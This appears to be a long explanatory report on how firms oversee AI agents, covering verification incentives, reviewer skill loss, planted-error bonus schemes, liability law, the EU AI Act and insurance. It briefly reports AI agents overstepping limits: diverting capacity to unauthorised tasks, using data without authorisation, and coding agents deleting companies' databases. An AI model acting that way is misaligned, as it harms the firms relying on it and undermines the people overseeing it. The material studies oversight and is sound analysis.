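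This seems to contradict Catalini and colleagues, who expect firms to verify too little. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions. In Pinter's account, owners lose the profit from any capacity their own agents divert, so they already have a strong reason to verify, and higher wages offset part of the gain. Catalini and colleagues include no such wage effect, and they assume that deployers bear only part of the harm.

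Pinter finds a clearer benefit when firms spend less on AI capacity and use the money for verification. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the shared risk fall. This holds for small changes from the amounts of capacity and verification that owners would choose for themselves. The company with the invoice agent could make a similar change by running fewer agents and checking them better, instead of adding checks to a growing fleet.

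The effect of wages depends on the strong assumption that agents respond to their firm's profits and have enough information to compare those profits with the unauthorised task. An invoice agent that only tries to empty its mailbox would not divert less if wages fell.

Instead of estimating the model from data, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms and collected 12 sets of answers. Their central values imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios the AI models supplied, that chance was much higher, at about 68% in one and 83% in the other. The low diversion was largely assumed, since most of the answers included a direct figure for how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Pinter suggests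 that researchers could measure how much capacity real agents divert and how this changes with market prices and firms' reward rules.

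## Incentives inside the firm

The manager who decides to run an agent often bears even less of the harm than the company does. Suppose the accounts department pays for the clerk's time, while the company as a whole absorbs the losses from wrong payments. A check that costs $0.67 and saves the company $0.80 then costs the department $0.67 and saves it nothing, so the manager can improve the department's results by dropping the check. The clerk may also gain little from checking well, and may lose the skill to do it.

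### Who decides to deploy

Targets for AI use usually count output, so they can reward managers for speed. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a team could get closer to its target for merged pull requests by reviewing less. People reviewed a smaller share of the code afterwards, although this doesn't prove the target was the cause.

Budgets can have a similar effect. In Gravitee's June survey, 31% of firms were deploying agents specifically to reduce headcount. If a firm's budget for next year already counts the clerks' wages as saved, it may have nobody left to check the payments. Eight in ten organisations felt pressure to deploy agents before security was fully in place, and for more than a third, the pressure came from the boardroom.

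Many employees can also build agents without asking anyone. Insurance Journal (2025) reported on a survey by the consultancy EY in which two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy their own agents in some form. Only 60% of those companies had a formal, organisation-wide policy for this, so about 27% of all the companies surveyed allowed it without one.

Agents that employees build often work through their creator's account, so the security team has no new account to approve. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes records from customers of Nudge Security, which sells software for finding such tools. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. An agent may also keep its creator's access after the creator changes jobs within the company.

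Departments may not use their company's central approval process. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 leaders at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. About 70% said their company managed AI approvals centrally, yet respondents reported that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. Half said the head of AI governance could halt an important project alone, while 42% said this required the board or the chief executive. Someone trying to stop a profitable but risky agent may therefore have to persuade the people who wanted it.

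EY also found that 85% put speed to market first, but the wording of the question probably raised that figure. The only alternative was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which even a careful company might reject.

Optro, which sells AI governance software, found a similar lack of approval for agents specifically. According to IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*, 45% of Optro's respondents knew or suspected that agents are often deployed "without formal approval or review". The figure counts respondents, including those who only suspected it, so it is not the share of agents that lack approval.

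The people who build agents seem more worried about whether they are ready than the leaders who order them. Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring AI, surveyed 260 engineers, architects and leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents, and 75% of developers and engineers, said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. In the same survey, 46% of builders said their organisation had agreed, documented criteria for when an agent is ready, compared with 58% of leaders.

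A larger survey gave almost the same result when it asked about safeguards. That question is more direct than asking whether engineers feel prepared, since few ever fully do, whatever safeguards they have. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 62% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, says firms avoid restricting a new agent because they don't want to disrupt useful work. He says they plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do.

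When an agent fails, it is often unclear whose job it was to prevent the failure. The Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, 18% said the business or product owner, and 15% were unsure. If the security team is held responsible for an agent that the sales department chose, the sales manager has less reason to limit what the agent can do.

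Sekuj suggests that sharing responsibility helps. Where engineering and leadership were jointly accountable, 22% of builders expected to rebuild much of what they had deployed, compared with 70% where engineering alone was accountable. The shares who had found an agent using data without authorisation were 39% and 63%. However, the same article also gives 70% and 63% as the results for builders who had deployed too fast, so one of the two groups may be mislabelled. Even if both labels are correct, companies that share responsibility may be better managed in general.

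### Why good checking gets harder to buy

A company can tell a clerk to check the agent's work, but it usually can't see how carefully the clerk does it. It could instead pay a bonus for each correct result, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI gets more reliable. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

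Suppose an agent errs with probability *p*. A reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), and the effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*). The company pays a bonus *B* whenever the final result is correct.

Reviewer's expected gain: *B* × [1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*)] − *c*(*e*)

Best effort for the reviewer: *B* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Bonus needed for that effort: *B* = *c*′(*e*) / [*p* × *q*′(*e*)]

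The marks in the second line stand for the effect of a little more effort, so the reviewer stops adding effort when the extra bonus equals the extra cost. For any chosen level of effort, only *p* changes as the agent improves, so the bonus needed to sustain that effort is proportional to 1/*p*. Cutting the agent's errors from 10% to 1% multiplies that bonus by ten.

Suppose a careful check of the invoice agent's work takes effort the clerk values at $0.40 and catches 80% of errors, while approving without looking catches none. The clerk will check only if *B* × *p* × 0.8 is at least $0.40. The table compares the bonuses with those under a scheme, described below, that plants errors.

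| Payments that are wrong | Bonus per correct payment | Bonuses for 1,000 payments | Bonuses with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4,900 | $400 |
| 1% | $50 | $49,900 | $400 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499,900 | $400 |

Almost all this money rewards the clerk for payments the agent got right anyway. No company would pay $49,900 to prevent eight wrong payments of $200 each, so it would accept less careful checking instead.

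More complex bonuses don't remove the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that as the error rate *p* approaches zero, the cost grows without limit under any payment rule that depends only on which results are correct. This includes bonuses for a high overall score, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. The cost may grow more slowly than 1/*p*, however. For a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, their general result shows only that it grows at least in line with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% would then double the minimum cost instead of multiplying it by ten.

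The result also depends on the assumption that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the clerk $50 for each error that got through, the clerk would have the same reason to check as with a $50 bonus, at almost no cost to the company. Employers can rarely impose large fines, but they can dismiss people, which has a similar effect. But careful reviewers miss errors too. At an error rate of 0.1%, a clerk who carefully checked 200 payments a day would still miss one about every 25 working days, so the company couldn't treat a single miss as proof of carelessness.

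A company can partly avoid the paradox by choosing which payments people review, because *p* is the error rate among the payments the clerk sees. If software clears the routine bills and 10% of the rest are wrong, the necessary bonus is $5, even when the agent's overall error rate is far below 1%. This works only for errors that the software can flag as suspicious.

People also check for reasons the model leaves out, such as professional pride or concern for a supplier. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers did not examine whether a bonus would have made them more careful. There is some experimental evidence that pay matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that varied with the AI's confidence and found that they improved the joint performance of people and AI. It also found that the bonuses made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks,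 and could lead people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company picks a small random share of tasks, makes the AI give a wrong answer on each, and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer knows the scheme exists but not which tasks contain planted errors. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the company plants, not on how many the AI makes on its own.

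If 2% of the invoice agent's payments contain planted errors and the clerk catches 80% of them, the bonus for each catch has to be $25 for the clerk to earn an average of $0.40 per payment checked (0.02 × 0.8 × $25). In a batch of 1,000 payments, the clerk would catch about 16 of the 20 planted errors and earn about $400 in bonuses, however reliable the agent was. Looking for those errors would also uncover most of the real ones.

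An ordinary spot check doesn't have this effect. If the agent makes errors on 1% of payments and the company examines 20 at random, there is an 82% chance that all 20 were correct before the clerk saw them. In that case, a clerk who approved everything would get a perfect score, whereas the same clerk would get zero on 20 planted errors.

The planted errors have to look real. If the clerk learns that planted invoices always have a misspelled supplier name, they can look only for misspellings and miss a forged bank account. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes are more realistic, but a company with a reliable agent may not have many.

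Planting errors also requires more care with agents than with data labelling, the main example Yin and colleagues use. A wrong label can be corrected later, but the company must stop a planted payment from reaching the bank even if the clerk approves it. Telling the clerk that the company, not the agent, created the errors might avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about. The guarantee that planted errors maintain effort is a mathematical result about a reviewer who responds rationally to bonuses, and tired clerks with other work to do might respond less.

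### When workers choose to check

Many employees decide for themselves whether to use an agent and how closely to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. The worker and the employer both benefit from success, but they value it differently and bear different costs.

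The paper's illustrative numbers show how their interests can diverge. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65%. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers for a worker of medium speed.

| Worker's choice | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Poor checker: delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
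| Good checker: delegates and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain from using the AI. The poor checker saves enough effort to make up for a lower success rate, but the employer loses. More checking would help the employer, but this worker finds too few errors to justify the effort. The result does not depend on carelessness or misplaced trust.

A small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in behaviour. In this model, if delegating one task is worthwhile for the worker, delegating all of them is. With the other numbers unchanged, a much faster worker whose checking ability is just below a certain threshold does everything by hand, but one just above it delegates everything and checks at nearly 90% of the maximum effort. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the change would probably be less abrupt across a whole job.

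In this example, the poor checker harms the employer partly because the agent succeeds less often than the clerk. If the agent succeeded more often, delegating without checking would improve the average result, though rare disasters could still make it a bad choice.

Workers may also misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. In the model, a better AI always improves their joint output if the worker judges the AI correctly, but it can make the output worse if the worker overrates it and reduces their effort too much.

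Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 payments, and the clerk catches 16, so four get through. An upgrade cuts the errors to ten. If the clerk believes the new agent is almost perfect and stops checking, all ten get through, and the company makes more than twice as many wrong payments as it did before the upgrade.

This example shows how the paradox could arise, but not how often it does. Qi and Wang cite a randomised experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. The experiment shows that people can misjudge a tool even after using it, but it used tools from early 2025 and measured beliefs about speed, not errors.

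Qi and Wang suggest two remedies. A company can correct workers' beliefs, for example by showing the clerk how many errors the agent made last month. It can also charge workers or their departments for part of the AI's cost, so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Charging the full cost can be best when the AI is cheap, but if it is expensive, workers may stop using it. Correcting beliefs isn't always profitable, because a clerk who underrates the agent checks its work more than is best for the clerk, and the extra care may benefit the company.

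### How reviewers lose skill

Even a well-paid and attentive reviewer needs to know what a mistake looks like. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) builds on a model by Singh and colleagues of the "human fallback", people's ability to catch the AI's mistakes. People build this ability by working through cases and lose it when they only approve them.

The model gives the smallest share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill. Call this share *h*. Skill grows when a person diagnoses a failure, at a rate *φ*, and fades at a rate *γ* on the cases the person only approves. If the AI fails in a share *π* of cases, gains and losses balance when *hφπ* = (1 − *h*)*γ*. Rearranging this gives the formula:

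*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

As the AI becomes more reliable, people need to work through a larger share of cases, because each case offers less chance to learn from a failure. Bauer estimates that software developers need to work through 75% of cases when the AI fails in 30% of them, and radiologists 92% when it fails in 10%. With the same learning and forgetting rates, developers would need to work through 99% of cases if the AI failed in only 1%, so it would save them almost no work.

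These percentages shouldn't guide a company's staffing. In the formula, people learn only from failures, but clerks also learn what is normal from ordinary bills. If working through an ordinary case restored as much skill as people lose by approving one, they would never need to work through more than half the cases, however reliable the AI became. The estimate for software also implies very fast forgetting, because developers would have to work through 47% of cases to keep their skill even if every case were a failure. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose the values from published research and did not measure skill loss directly.

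The most direct measurement Bauer cites is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI assistance, the share of their unassisted colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Other researchers have contested the causal interpretation, and the paper carries a correction. The doctors were also using AI to help them look, which is different from supervising an agent that acts alone.

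Reviewers may have less reason to keep up their skills if employers can't recognise those skills. Bauer cites a study by Galdin and Silbert of an online labour market before and after large language models became available. Freelancers' written applications had helped employers predict who would complete a job successfully, but afterwards they were almost no help. In the researchers' simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The study was not about freelancers' ability to check AI, but a clerk who is good at spotting forged bills may also struggle to prove it.

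The supply of new reviewers is a longer-term concern. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents take over the routine work through which beginners become experts. Suppose a company needs ten expert reviewers, one retires each year, and a beginner takes five years to train. If the company stops hiring beginners, it will still have ten experts after five years, because those already in training will replace the ones who retire. After ten years, it will have five. The manager who stopped the hiring will save money for the first five years and may leave before the shortage begins.

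The company can't rely on hiring experts from its competitors if they have all stopped training beginners too. But it might need fewer reviewers by then, or find faster ways to train them. The argument is a prediction about careers that take years to develop, so even strong evidence of fewer junior jobs today wouldn't show how many experts there will be later.

Deliberate practice could plausibly limit the loss. The clerk could process a random 5% of the bills by hand each week and work through past forgeries once a month. Beginners could do the same before they see live payments. This would give them all experience of both normal bills and serious failures, including types too rare to appear in an ordinary month.

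Planted errors could add to that experience, but the number that keeps a reviewer attentive may be too small to preserve skill. In Bauer's formula, adding 2% planted errors to a 1% failure rate lowers the share of cases that developers must work through only from 99% to 97%. The formula probably exaggerates the problem, since a well-chosen planted error may teach a reviewer more than an average mistake. Planting errors would still take up paid hours now to prevent losses that may be years away, so a department judged on this year's savings would probably need senior management to require it.

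## Legal responsibility and insurance

Senior managers have more reason to pay for careful checking if their company has to compensate the people its AI agents harm. The law often makes the company pay, but not for every kind of loss, and few legal rules mention AI agents. Several overlapping laws apply to agents in the EU, according to *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The guide notes that traditional liability rules assume clearly defined roles, which agents can blur.

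### Who pays for one wrong payment

Suppose a forged invoice leads the invoice agent to send $8,000 meant for the cleaning firm to a fraudster. Nobody notices for two months. In that time, the cleaning firm borrows money at a cost of $200 and turns down a job that would have earned it $3,000, because it can't pay extra staff. One of its cleaners gets her wages late and owes her landlord a $50 late fee.

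| Loss | Amount | Who probably pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen payment | $8,000 | The company with the agent | It still owes the cleaning firm |
| Cost of borrowing | $200 | The company with the agent | Contracts and late-payment laws often entitle suppliers to interest |
| Lost job | $3,000 | The cleaning firm | It would have to prove that the company should have foreseen this loss |
| Late fee | $50 | The cleaner | She has no contract with the company |

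The company pays $8,200 of the $11,250, or 73%. If the agent had overlooked the bill, the company would still have its $8,000 and would pay only $200 of the remaining $3,250, or about 6%. The company therefore has a much stronger legal reason to guard against forged bills than against forgotten ones.

The $8,000 is the easiest part to settle because it is a debt. The company still owes the money whether a clerk or an agent sent the payment to the wrong account, although a court might decide differently if the fraudster had broken into the cleaning firm's own email. Liability for the other losses depends on whether the company was at fault, and the legal status of the software makes that harder to decide.

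### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. The agent's authorised acts bind the principal, and the agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't accept duties or pay damages. Courts can treat it as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company that uses one can't avoid a debt by blaming the software.

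But this status can make a victim's claim harder. If a clerk carelessly harms someone while working, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the clerk well. That rule requires a careless employee, and software can't be careless in the legal sense. The victim may instead have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. A victim might therefore have a simpler claim if a clerk approved the forged bill without reading it than if an agent paid it alone.

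In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

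Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

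The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has limited authority. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from earlier law on tools that followed fixed programs. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't show whether a well-written term would have protected the airline.

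Moffatt bought the tickets after getting advice from a chatbot, whereas a payment agent makes the transaction itself. The tribunal's view that the company is responsible should still apply, since payment software is as much a part of a company's systems as a chatbot is of its website. But Moffatt won by showing reasonable reliance on a misleading statement. The cleaning firm received no statement from the invoice agent, so it would need a different kind of claim.

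Compensation also goes only to people who pursue it. Moffatt waited almost 15 months from the first refund request to the decision. If the chatbot had misled 20 customers in the same way and only one had made a claim, the airline would have paid for 5% of the harm.

### Negligence and the cost of a check

Someone without a contract, such as the cleaner, usually has to prove negligence. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused her loss. Courts in common-law countries such as the US and the UK are reluctant to recognise such a duty for purely financial losses, so her claim for the $50 would probably fail. She would have a better chance if a machine controlled by an agent had injured her.

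Where a duty exists, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This is the same as the break-even rule for checking, except that it counts all the harm, not only the company's share.

In the earlier example, a $0.67 check prevented $0.80 of damage on average, but a company that bore only half the damage had no reason to run the check. Under Hand's test, skipping it would be negligent, and the company would have to pay for the other half too. Courts don't always reason this way, but the example shows how negligence law can increase the share of harm that a company bears.

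Negligence law affects how carefully a company checks its agents' work more than how many agents it runs. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day, and the company checks them all but still misses ten $200 errors. Because it took reasonable care, it isn't liable in negligence for any harm those errors cause outsiders. If it doubles the number of payments, this uncompensated harm doubles too. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would make the company take the harm into account when deciding how many agents to run.

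*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that liability leads firms to take the right amount of care under ideal conditions, including perfect information and courts that work properly. Victims of AI agents rarely have such information. The cleaning firm knows that its money didn't arrive but not whether anyone checked the new bank details, and the company that does know has no reason to volunteer that information.

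### Passing the bill to the platform or the developer

After paying the cleaning firm, the company may try to recover its money from the platform. Standard software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid over a set period, and exclude lost profits. If the contract caps liability at the last year's fees and the company paid $1,200 in that time, it can recover at most $1,200 of its $8,200, even if a fault in the platform caused the wrong payment. The platform may face a similar cap when it claims from the developer.

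These terms don't change what the cleaning firm receives, only which firms bear the loss. They can still affect safety, because they determine which firm gains from preventing the next error. The deployer should bear some of the loss, since only it can compare a bill with its purchase orders. But if one fault in the platform costs 1,000 deployers $8,200 each, the cap means the platform pays at most $1.2 million of the $8.2 million, about 15%, even though it is the firm that could fix the fault for everyone.

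The clerk is unlikely to have to pay, because victims usually claim from the employer, which has more money and is more likely to discipline a clerk than to sue one. People who run agents privately have no employer to pay for them. If the agent that removed a gym member from a waiting list had cost that member money, the member might have had to claim from the other customer who ran the agent.

Product liability gives some victims a claim against the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to Agent Liability EU, an anonymous online guide, the Directive can also apply to deployers who substantially modify an AI system. Contract terms can't exclude this liability, so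 the Directive raises the share of harm that software makers must pay for.

However, the Directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. If a defective agent erased a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The cleaning firm could claim nothing for its lost job. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as the cleaner's $50 fee.

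In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims fall under each country's ordinary rules.

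### What the EU AI Act requires

A regulator can require supervision before anyone suffers a loss. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* covers the system's design and applies to the provider, the Act's term for the firm that puts the system on the market. *Article 26* covers the system's use and applies to the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

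Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Most firms in Gravitee's survey couldn't fully reconstruct an agent's actions even a month later, so this would be a big change for them. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it may not help when the platform holds the records.

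The EU AI Act's oversight rules can't ensure that overseers pay attention. Article 14 requires systems to enable their overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But someone can know about this tendency and still click "allow" on a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A regulator can check whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer much more easily than whether that person reads the agent's requests.

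#### Which agents the duties would cover

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. The Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only if the agent is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes.

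| Agent's job | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Deciding whom to dismiss | Yes | The list includes decisions about working relationships |
| Assessing a person's credit | Yes | Credit assessment is a listed use |
| Paying suppliers' invoices | No | Paying bills is not a listed use |
| Editing a company's software | Usually not | Programming is not a listed use |
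| Answering an airline's customers | Usually not | Transparency rules apply instead |

The European Commission's *Employment* page confirms the first two rows. Even if the duties had already applied, they would probably not have covered the coding agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and Jason Lemkin. The Act imposes them on uses that threaten people's health, safety or basic rights, and a business can lose a lot of money without a threat to any of these.

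The line between the two groups depends heavily on what the provider says about its product. Under the European Commission's draft, a system presented as suitable for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A platform that sells agents "for every department" could therefore have to meet the design rules, since that includes human resources.

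A deployer can also become responsible as a provider. If a company takes a general office agent that is not high-risk and has it select job applicants, it has changed the agent's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. Dividing the work between several agents would not avoid this, because the draft guidelines treat connected agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

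*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start by listing every outside action the agent can take, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. A deployer could use the same list to decide what the agent is allowed to do.

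#### The delay and older systems

The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Its stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation still apply to agents in the meantime, and its transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that deal with people or generate content.

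High-risk systems already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring agent that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, while the same agent introduced a month later could not. This gives companies a reason to deploy before the starting date. Developers replace their models often, so the length of the exemption may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

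The European Parliament and Council also strengthened enforcement. The EU's AI Office can demand access to the systems it directly supervises, inspect premises and order companies to keep documents. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Unlike damages, fines don't require a victim who can prove a loss. They can make a company supervise its agents even when it would pay no damages, but they don't compensate the people harmed.

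### Rules in California and Singapore

California took a narrower approach in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made only by AI. The ban would apply to an agent that dismissed an employee by itself, but not to one that failed to pay a supplier. Its effect will depend on how much a person must do for a decision not to count as made only by AI. A manager who approves every dismissal an agent recommends is involved in the decision, but may do little to protect employees.

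IMDA's framework for Singapore covers far more kinds of work than either of these laws because it isn't limited to particular uses. Its advice on permissions and approval would suit the invoice agent well, but it is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. The framework could still affect liability if a court used its advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

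### Insurance as private supervision

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has its own reasons to supervise the agent. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can charge careful customers less, monitor customers, make them pay the first part of each loss, and refuse cover to firms without certain safeguards. They can also investigate claims and reject those where the customer broke the policy's terms. The invoice agent's insurer might require a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account, and ask for the call records after a loss.

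Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a company's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders, and the company is legally liable for all of it. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $50,000 of harm a year. The table shows what the company itself would save.

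| The company's position | Average yearly saving | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $20 million in assets | $50,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $1 million in assets | $5,000 | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that ignores the safeguard | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $50,000 | Yes |

The company with $1 million can't lose more than it has, so it ignores nine-tenths of the harm it might cause. Lawyers call this being judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance with a well-set premium would make the company pay in advance for all the harm. With the richer company, insurance that doesn't take safeguards into account makes things worse, because that company would have bought the safeguard if it were uninsured.

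Insurance also can't make up for missing liability. If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses in court, the insurer would expect to pay only that share. The safeguard would then cut a fair premium by $12,500, which wouldn't justify the safeguard's cost even if the insurer were perfectly informed.

#### When insurance makes firms more careful

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm when two conditions hold. First, something must be making firms less careful than they should be, such as too few assets or overconfidence. Second, the insurer must reduce that carelessness by more than its coverage adds to it. The article finds the most potential in rare disasters that hurt people other than a firm's customers, and less in small risks and faulty products, where the prospect of losing customers already gives firms a reason to be careful.

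The article's main example is the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, not the businesses that use agents. The invoice agent's ordinary errors cause small, frequent losses, and insurers would probably add little in such cases, according to the article. A small firm whose agents can shut down other companies' systems fits the argument better, because it could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

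The article also warns that insurers sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encourage customers to tick boxes and hide information. A policy that requires only "human approval" would invite box-ticking, because a company could comply by having a clerk approve everything. A limit on how much an agent can pay without approval would be easier to verify.

The article recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer or one that they own together. It would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by that developer alone, because this would only move the cost from one part of the business to another. The article's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company that might gain from such a requirement, although he states that it did not fund the research.

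*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives another reason why inspection matters more than the insurer's money. In its model, a firm promises to pay damages if its reviewers miss an AI's mistake. The promise can show buyers that the reviewers are good, because it costs less for a firm whose reviewers catch most mistakes. But buyers will believe the promise only up to the amount the firm and its insurer can pay.

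In the model, such a promise separates good firms from poor ones only for jobs within a range of values. If the firm and the insurer divide the risk in the best way, the width of this range is proportional to *W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*, where *W* is the firm's capital, *K* is the insurer's capital, *q* is the chance that an inspection reveals how good the reviewers are, and *λ* is the insurer's markup. This expression equals $6 million if the firm has $1 million, the insurer has $10 million and charges no markup, and inspections succeed half the time. Without inspections, it equals $1 million, however much capital the insurer has.

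An insurer that doesn't inspect can still move the range towards larger jobs but can't widen it. This result is theoretical. Bauer also finds that if buyers learn the inspection results, they no longer need the promise to tell good firms from poor ones.

#### Exclusions and new cover

Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI while others are starting to sell it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies. Around the same time, according to Bauer, other insurers began to sell dedicated AI liability cover, with limits of at least 10 million per organisation.

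An insurance policy that excludes harm caused by AI agents leaves the deployer to pay any damages itself. If the deployer can afford to pay, this may make it more careful than a policy whose price ignored its safeguards would. If it can't, the exclusion mainly hurts the victims, who can no longer get compensation from the insurer. Insurance written specifically for AI agents makes that compensation available again, but it makes deployers more careful only if the insurer checks how they supervise their agents.

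The clauses would probably make no difference to the cleaning firm. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would not normally pay for a job lost because of a late payment. The company might recover the stolen $8,000 under a separate crime or computer fraud policy, but that would repay the company, not its supplier.

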